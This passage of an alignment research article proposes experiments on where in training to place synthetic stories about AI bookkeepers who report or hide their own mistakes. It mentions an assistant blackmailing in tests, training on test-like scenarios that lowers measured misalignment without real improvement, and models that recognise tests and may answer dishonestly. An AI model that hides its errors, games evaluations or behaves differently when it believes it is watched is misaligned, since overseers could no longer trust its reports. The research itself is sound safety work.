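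Tice's team argued, in reply to Roger, that developers want the last training steps for capabilities. This argument is about the order of training, so a small loss of ability doesn't refute it. If a company trains on the stories last and then decides that its assistant needs another month of reinforcement learning on code, the new training may weaken the stories' effect. The company could train on the stories again afterwards, which would take little compute for 20 million tokens, but it would also have to repeat its safety tests.

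Experiments with late placement take little compute because researchers don't have to repeat the pretraining. They can try ten collections of stories on one assistant and compare each result with the original assistant. This removes the differences between pretraining runs that made the earlier placement results hard to interpret.

Because this training is easy to repeat, developers may adjust the material until it suits the test. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets on a finished assistant and found that training on scenarios like those in the test lowered the measured misalignment without improving the results of a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on such scenarios, almost never used blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

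### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have trained one copy of a model on a set of stories before post-training and another copy on the same stories afterwards. This comparison would show most directly whether placement matters, and the existing studies each supply only one side of it. Tice and colleagues tried, and Roger proposed, only placements before post-training. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on stories but gave their finished assistant only conversations. Slocum and colleagues started from finished assistants and used no stories about conduct.

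Baines and colleagues came closest to adding stories to a finished assistant when they transplanted the effect of their charter documents into one. But the model that learned from the documents had no assistant character, so the experiment can't show what the assistant would have learned from them.

The material for the comparison is already public. Aaron Silverbook has published the 5,000 novels and invited others to experiment with them, and Tice and colleagues' documents are also available. No one has run the comparison yet, and the existing late and early results can't be compared with each other because Slocum and colleagues measured beliefs about the world in a 70-billion-parameter assistant, while Tice and colleagues measured choices between two actions in models a tenth of that size.

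## How a placement effect could be tested

In the missing comparison, researchers would train copies of one model on the same stories at different points in training, then give every copy the same tests. Existing results suggest the timing, controls and number of runs it would need.

### A block of stories that moves

A laboratory can pack the stories into a short block and move the whole block to different points in training, keeping the number of stories and their share of the text the same at each point. Suppose it has 40,000 stories of about 2,500 tokens each, all about AI bookkeepers that report their own mistakes. That makes 100 million tokens, about seven times as many as in the first set of stories that produced an effect for Kutasov and colleagues. The laboratory mixes the stories evenly with 100 million tokens of web text. At about a million tokens per training step, the block takes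 about 190 steps wherever it is placed.

The mix of text within each training step also has to stay the same. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), which is about specialist text rather than fiction, argues that spreading scarce material among general text helps a model generalise, because no single step then consists mostly of that material.

The block goes in at one of five points. The token counts follow the training runs of Tice and colleagues, with reinforcement learning added.

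| Point | Position of the block | Training that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | After 50 of 500 billion tokens | 450 billion tokens of web text, midtraining, all post-training |
| Midtraining | After 25 of 50 billion tokens | 25 billion tokens of midtraining, all post-training |
| End of base training | After midtraining | All post-training |
| Before reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning |
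| After reinforcement learning | On the finished assistant | None |

The earliest block of fiction shouldn't come at the very start of training, when a model can't yet follow a story. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 pretraining runs of small models. The models began to give non-random answers after about 2 billion tokens, and measures of how well they encoded grammar and meaning had nearly settled by about 20 billion. The largest model had only 410 million parameters, but the timing was similar at every size tested.

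All the models then go through the same final round of benign fine-tuning, so that even stories added after reinforcement learning are followed by more training. This round could use a billion tokens of customer-service conversations and legal documents, which would be unlike anything in the earlier stages. The laboratory should save copies after 125, 250 and 500 million tokens as well as at the end, to see whether each effect is still fading or has levelled off.

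### What the other models read

The simplest control gives every model a block of fiction at all five points. A treated model gets the bookkeeper stories at one point and unrelated fiction, such as sea voyages and murder mysteries without any AIs, at the other four. The control model gets unrelated fiction at all five. Every model therefore trains on the same amount of fiction for the same number of steps, and one control model serves for all five placements. The laboratory can compare two placements by subtracting one finished assistant's misalignment rate from the other's.

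The drawback is that every assistant is trained on plain prose after its reinforcement learning. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reports that training a finished assistant directly on synthetic documents makes its preferences less coherent. The damage should be similar in all the models, but it could hide small differences between them. Testing a few assistants without this final block of training would show how serious the damage is.

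Another set of models is trained on plain exposition of the same conduct. For each story, a language model writes a short account of what the bookkeeper does and why, without plot or dialogue. These accounts contain the same acts as the stories in far fewer words, so unrelated fiction makes up the difference in tokens. Comparing the two sets of models shows whether telling the conduct as a story makes any difference. The stories and accounts should both describe what the AI does rather than what it refrains from doing, because Baines and colleagues cite evidence that models learn imperfectly from documents containing negations.

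One more group of models, or arm, is trained on stories about bookkeepers who hide their mistakes, added at the end of base training. This brings the total to twelve arms, since the other stories and the exposition are each tested at five placements and there is one control.

### What each explanation predicts

Four explanations of a placement effect make different predictions about these arms:

- *Recency* is the argument that the last stories have the most influence.
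- *Early depth* is the argument that the effect of early stories is the hardest to remove.
- *Content close to the test* means that documents change behaviour only in situations like those they describe, wherever they come in training.
- *Salience* is OpenAI's suggestion that documents about good or bad conduct make failures easier to correct in post-training.

The table gives the predicted effect after the final round, compared with unrelated fiction. "Better" means a lower misalignment rate.

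| Arm | Recency | Early depth | Content close to the test | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories in early pretraining | Slightly better | Much better | Better on near tests only | Better |
| Stories in midtraining | Slightly better | Better | Better on near tests only | Better |
| Stories at the end of base training | Better | Better | Better on near tests only | Better |
| Stories before reinforcement learning | Better | Slightly better | Better on near tests only | Better if this stage rewards good conduct |
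| Stories after reinforcement learning | Much better | Slightly better | Better on near tests only | Little change |
| Exposition at each point | Same order as the stories | Same order as the stories | At least as good as the stories | About as good as the stories |
| Stories about hidden mistakes | Worse | Worse | Worse on near tests only | Better |

If fiction works through salience, stories added after reinforcement learning should have little effect, because the only training left is on customer service and law, which doesn't teach the model to report its mistakes. Salience can help in the earlier arms only if post-training does teach good conduct, so the reinforcement learning should include mathematics, code and some conversations scored for honesty.

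More than one explanation may be right. If late stories have a larger effect than early ones at first but a smaller one after further training, the results will fit recency at the start of the final round and early depth at the end. Testing the saved copies of the model would show the change. Either recency or early depth could also combine with the stories' similarity to the test, in which case placement would matter only on near tests.

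None of the four predicts Tice and colleagues' finding with aligned documents that midtraining placement did worst. If midtraining still did worst with a fixed block, the lower concentration of aligned documents in their midtraining data couldn't be the cause of that result.

### Separating the learning rate from the position

Moving the block keeps the amount and format of the text constant, but the learning rate and the amount of later training still change with its position. Three smaller experiments can separate the effects of these two factors.

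**The laboratory can hold the learning rate schedule fixed while moving the stories.** Under the schedules that Tice and colleagues used, a block of stories in early pretraining would have a learning rate close to 3 × 10⁻⁴, while the last two blocks would probably use the 8 × 10⁻⁵ of supervised fine-tuning. The laboratory therefore repeats the experiment with the rate starting at 8 × 10⁻⁵ and falling to zero in every block, after which the surrounding stage resumes its usual schedule. In pretraining, the interruption lasts only 190 of about 120,000 steps. If the differences between placements disappear, the learning rate caused them.

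Another test keeps the stories at the end of base training and varies how much ordinary midtraining text follows them before post-training begins, using 0, 1, 5 or 25 billion tokens. Each length needs its own control. The longest version has as much text after the stories as the midtraining arm does, so if the two models behave alike, the amount of later text explains why midtraining and the end of base training differ. Testing four lengths rather than two also makes it possible to estimate the level at which the effect stops fading.

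One test is to swap the order of two blocks of stories. One model is trained first on stories about bookkeepers who report their mistakes, then on stories about bookkeepers who hide them. Another is trained on the same blocks in the opposite order, and both are trained at a constant learning rate. Suppose the control hides its errors on 40 per cent of the questions, the model trained on the honest bookkeepers last does so on 34 per cent, and the other model on 46 per cent. Order alone would then make a difference of 12 percentage points, with the later block having more influence. The hypothesis that earlier training has a deeper effect predicts the reverse. Equal rates would mean that order makes no difference when the blocks are this close together in training.

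The swap is directly relevant to Roger's question of whether order or content makes alignment last. Another version would require new pretraining runs, with one block in early pretraining and the other at the end of base training in some runs, and the reverse in others. Every model would still be trained on the same text.

### What to measure

The laboratory should test every model just after its block of stories and again after each later stage. It can then use the series of misalignment rates for each placement to calculate the retained share over any period.

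Ettinger and colleagues warn that a model's scores partway through pretraining depend heavily on the learning rate at that moment. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they suggest lowering the rate to zero at regular intervals before testing. The laboratory can do this on a copy of the model and discard it after testing, while the main run continues at its normal rate.

A test must use the same prompt wording before and after post-training, which the placement experiment did not do. Tice and colleagues found that the control had the strongest tendency to pick whichever answer came first, so if a test used only one answer order, a difference in this tendency could look like a difference in conduct.

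The tests should cover situations at different distances from the stories:

- *Near tests* put the model in charge of a firm's accounts, where it has made an error and must choose whether to report it.
- *Distant tests* concern honesty elsewhere. In one conversation, for example, the user thanks the assistant for advice that it now has reason to think was wrong.
- *Agentic tests* give the model files and tools, with an error in its own earlier work. It can report the error, correct it silently or leave it alone.

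Base models can answer only the near tests reliably, so the other measurements have to begin after supervised fine-tuning. The agentic tests also need a more capable model than those in the placement experiment. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their 6.9-billion-parameter models couldn't handle long tasks with tools.

A model might also behave well only because it recognises a test. To check this, the laboratory can write each task in two versions, one with the clear dilemma and two options typical of a safety test, and the other built from ordinary business records. If the stories reduce hidden errors by 10 points in both versions, recognition is unlikely to explain the effect. If the reduction is 10 points in the first version and 1 in the second, the stories may have taught the model what tests look like. Asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested adds some evidence, but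 a model that behaves differently in tests might not answer honestly.

Finally, each model should answer questions about the plots, to distinguish a failure to learn the stories from a failure of transfer.

### How many runs each arm needs

Two models trained on identical data can behave differently because of their random seeds. Tice and colleagues' error bars don't cover this variation, and neither do the error bars on Sam and colleagues' safety scores, which are averages over five samples of each model's answers.

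The number of runs needed in each arm is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs with different seeds, and δ is the difference the experiment should be able to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. With a spread of 3 points and a difference of 5, the formula gives

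n = 2 × 7.84 × 9 / 25 ≈ 5.6

so each arm needs six runs. This is slightly optimistic, because the formula treats the spread as known. A laboratory that has to estimate it from the same six runs has closer to a 74 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and a seventh run would bring that back to 80.

Small differences take many training runs to detect. After post-training, Tice and colleagues' model with aligned documents throughout differed by 2 points from their model with those documents in continued pretraining. Confirming a gap of that size would take 36 runs per arm, whereas two would be enough for the 11 points between the throughout and midtraining models. Five placements also allow ten pairwise comparisons. Testing all of them would require a stricter threshold, so a comparison that needs six runs per arm would need ten. Naming one or two comparisons in advance would require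 fewer runs. Testing whether placement matters more for stories than for exposition involves four arms at once, which would double the six runs per arm to twelve.

All this depends on the assumed spread of 3 points. If the true figure were 5, the experiment would need 16 runs per arm.

The best public evidence on how much results vary between random seeds comes from van der Wal and colleagues, who compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes. Accuracy on ordinary tests was generally consistent, and Tice and colleagues cite this stability as a partial answer to the objection that they trained each model only once. But the runs agreed only moderately on individual answers (about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so similar overall scores can come from quite different answers. Gender bias scores also varied widely between seeds, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute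 to unreliable tests. A new test of whether AIs hide their errors could be unreliable in the same way.

Two of the 50 runs, both among the ten largest models, had sudden jumps in training loss and worse final scores. If one large run in five had this problem, an arm of six would contain at least one such run about three times in four. The laboratory should decide beforehand which jumps in loss disqualify a run, so that it can't discard a model because it dislikes its behaviour.

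The study didn't measure misalignment, and it used base models with far fewer than 6.9 billion parameters, so it can't confirm the 3 points. The laboratory should train the six control models first, measure the spread in their misalignment rates and recalculate the number of runs before training the models in the other arms. Six runs would give only a rough estimate of the spread, though a better one than a guess.

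### What the full design would cost

Twelve arms with six runs each make 72 runs. Tice and colleagues say one full run costs $35,000 and uses about 20,000 GPU-hours, so all 72 would cost $2.52 million and use about 1.44 million GPU-hours.

Most of that money would go to repeating the same pretraining. The models with later stories are trained on the same data as the control until their story block begins, so they can branch from the control's saved copies. Only the control and the two arms with early stories or early exposition need their own pretraining. Those 18 full runs would cost $630,000, and the branches would bring the total to less than $700,000. Branching also makes comparisons between the later placements more precise, because the models share a pretraining run. Comparisons with the early arms don't gain this precision, so they still need all six seeds.

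These figures exclude reinforcement learning. The two arms with text added after this stage can share the control's run, but the other ten arms need 60 separate runs. At the same price, every 1,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning per run would add $105,000. The total cost therefore depends heavily on how long this stage lasts. Ettinger and colleagues extended the reinforcement learning of their 32-billion-parameter model by 21 days on 224 GPUs. That is about 113,000 GPU-hours, more than five times what Tice and colleagues used for an entire run with a much smaller model.

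### A cheaper version from public checkpoints

A laboratory without this budget could start from one of Olmo 3's published intermediate versions, usually called checkpoints. The 7-billion-parameter model trains at 7,700 tokens per second on each GPU, and the Allen Institute prices a GPU-hour at $2. These figures give the following costs:

| Training | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 36 | $72 |
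| A branch of 10 billion tokens | 361 | $720 |
| A branch of 16 billion tokens | 577 | $1,150 |
| The rest of pretraining, starting after 1 trillion tokens | 178,000 | $356,000 |

The institute already uses short training runs to choose its midtraining data. In a typical trial, it trains one copy of a checkpoint on 5 billion tokens of the candidate material and 5 billion of web text, then compares it with a copy trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. It ran 80 such trials for mathematics. The same approach would work for stories, with tests of behaviour in place of mathematics scores.

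A cheap placement experiment would begin at the end of Olmo 3's pretraining and omit the two early arms. Each branch would get the institute's 10-billion-token sample of its midtraining data, about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning and the final round, with the blocks of stories or unrelated fiction between these stages. That comes to about 16 billion tokens per branch. The remaining ten arms, with six branches each, would cost about $69,000 before reinforcement learning, and less if they shared their common stages.

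Such an experiment can't show whether the effect of early stories lasts. If stories were added after the first trillion tokens, finishing pretraining would cost another $356,000 for a single model. The laboratory could instead stop 50 billion tokens after adding them, at a cost of about $3,600, but that is only 1 per cent of the text that would normally follow. The shorter run would show how quickly the effect begins to fade, but not the level at which it stops fading.

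The branches would also share one pretraining run. Changing the seeds in the later stages would measure only the variation from those stages, so six consistent results might still reflect a peculiarity of Olmo 3. Repeating part of the experiment on another open model would help, though the two models would differ in much more than their seeds.

The finished Olmo 3 already has a low misalignment rate on the existing test, which leaves little room for improvement. The laboratory would need harder questions, on which the control chooses badly perhaps 30 or 40 per cent of the time.

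The cheaper version would have one advantage over the full one, though, because it would use a more capable model. The assistant that Tice and colleagues trained without synthetic documents scored 0.35 on a test of school mathematics, compared with 0.86 for Olmo 3 7B. With a more capable model, the agentic tests are more likely to measure its conduct instead of its inability to finish the task.

A shortcut that takes even less compute is *grafting*, which adds the parameter changes from document training to a finished assistant, as Baines and colleagues did with their charter documents. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* finds that beliefs learned this way carry over and that the result resembles true midtraining. But the paper tested that resemblance with only 200,000 instruction examples after midtraining and no reinforcement learning. It suggests that grafting may work because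 the documents interact little with general post-training.

For stories, that is one of the things the experiment is meant to test, so grafting can't replace it, but it would make a useful extra arm. The laboratory could graft the changes from the end-of-base stories onto the control assistant and compare the result with the assistant trained on those stories before post-training. If the grafted assistant behaves worse, post-training has probably built on the stories. If it behaves better, post-training has probably weakened their effect.

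### Looking inside the models

The tests show whether placement matters but not what the model has kept from the stories. *Data attribution* methods estimate which training documents made a particular answer more likely. A simple version uses the same product of gradients that predicts forgetting. For a document d and an answer a, it adds up, over every step t that used the document,

score(d, a) = Σ η_t × (g_d · g_a)

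where η_t is the learning rate at that step, g_d is the gradient for the document and g_a the gradient for the answer. A positive score means that training on the document made the answer more probable at the time.

Suppose an assistant reports an error in its accounts. If supervised fine-tuning examples have much higher attribution scores for that answer than the stories do, the assistant may have learned the habit mainly in post-training. Attribution could also identify the thousand most influential of the 40,000 stories. The laboratory could then train a branch without them and see whether the effect shrinks. This check is needed because the score measures a document's initial effect but doesn't show whether later training reversed it, so an early story can have a high score and no remaining effect. Tice and colleagues list attribution among the future uses of their models.

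Comparing the models' activations comes closer to measuring what remains. Sam and colleagues recently did this with linear probes, which separated safe from harmful text more cleanly when the safety data had started earlier. The pattern was clearest in the last layer but also appeared in the first and thirteenth, and it persisted after instruction tuning. For the bookkeepers, a probe would have to separate passages in which an AI reports a mistake from passages in which it hides one.

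Such a probe would be most useful where the stories' effect on behaviour had disappeared. If it still separated the two kinds of passage better in the treated model than in the control, the stories would have left a trace, though perhaps only as knowledge that the model no longer acts on. The laboratory could then shift both models' activations along the direction for reporting mistakes. If the same small shift made the treated model report many more mistakes but hardly changed the control, later training had probably suppressed the habit without removing it.
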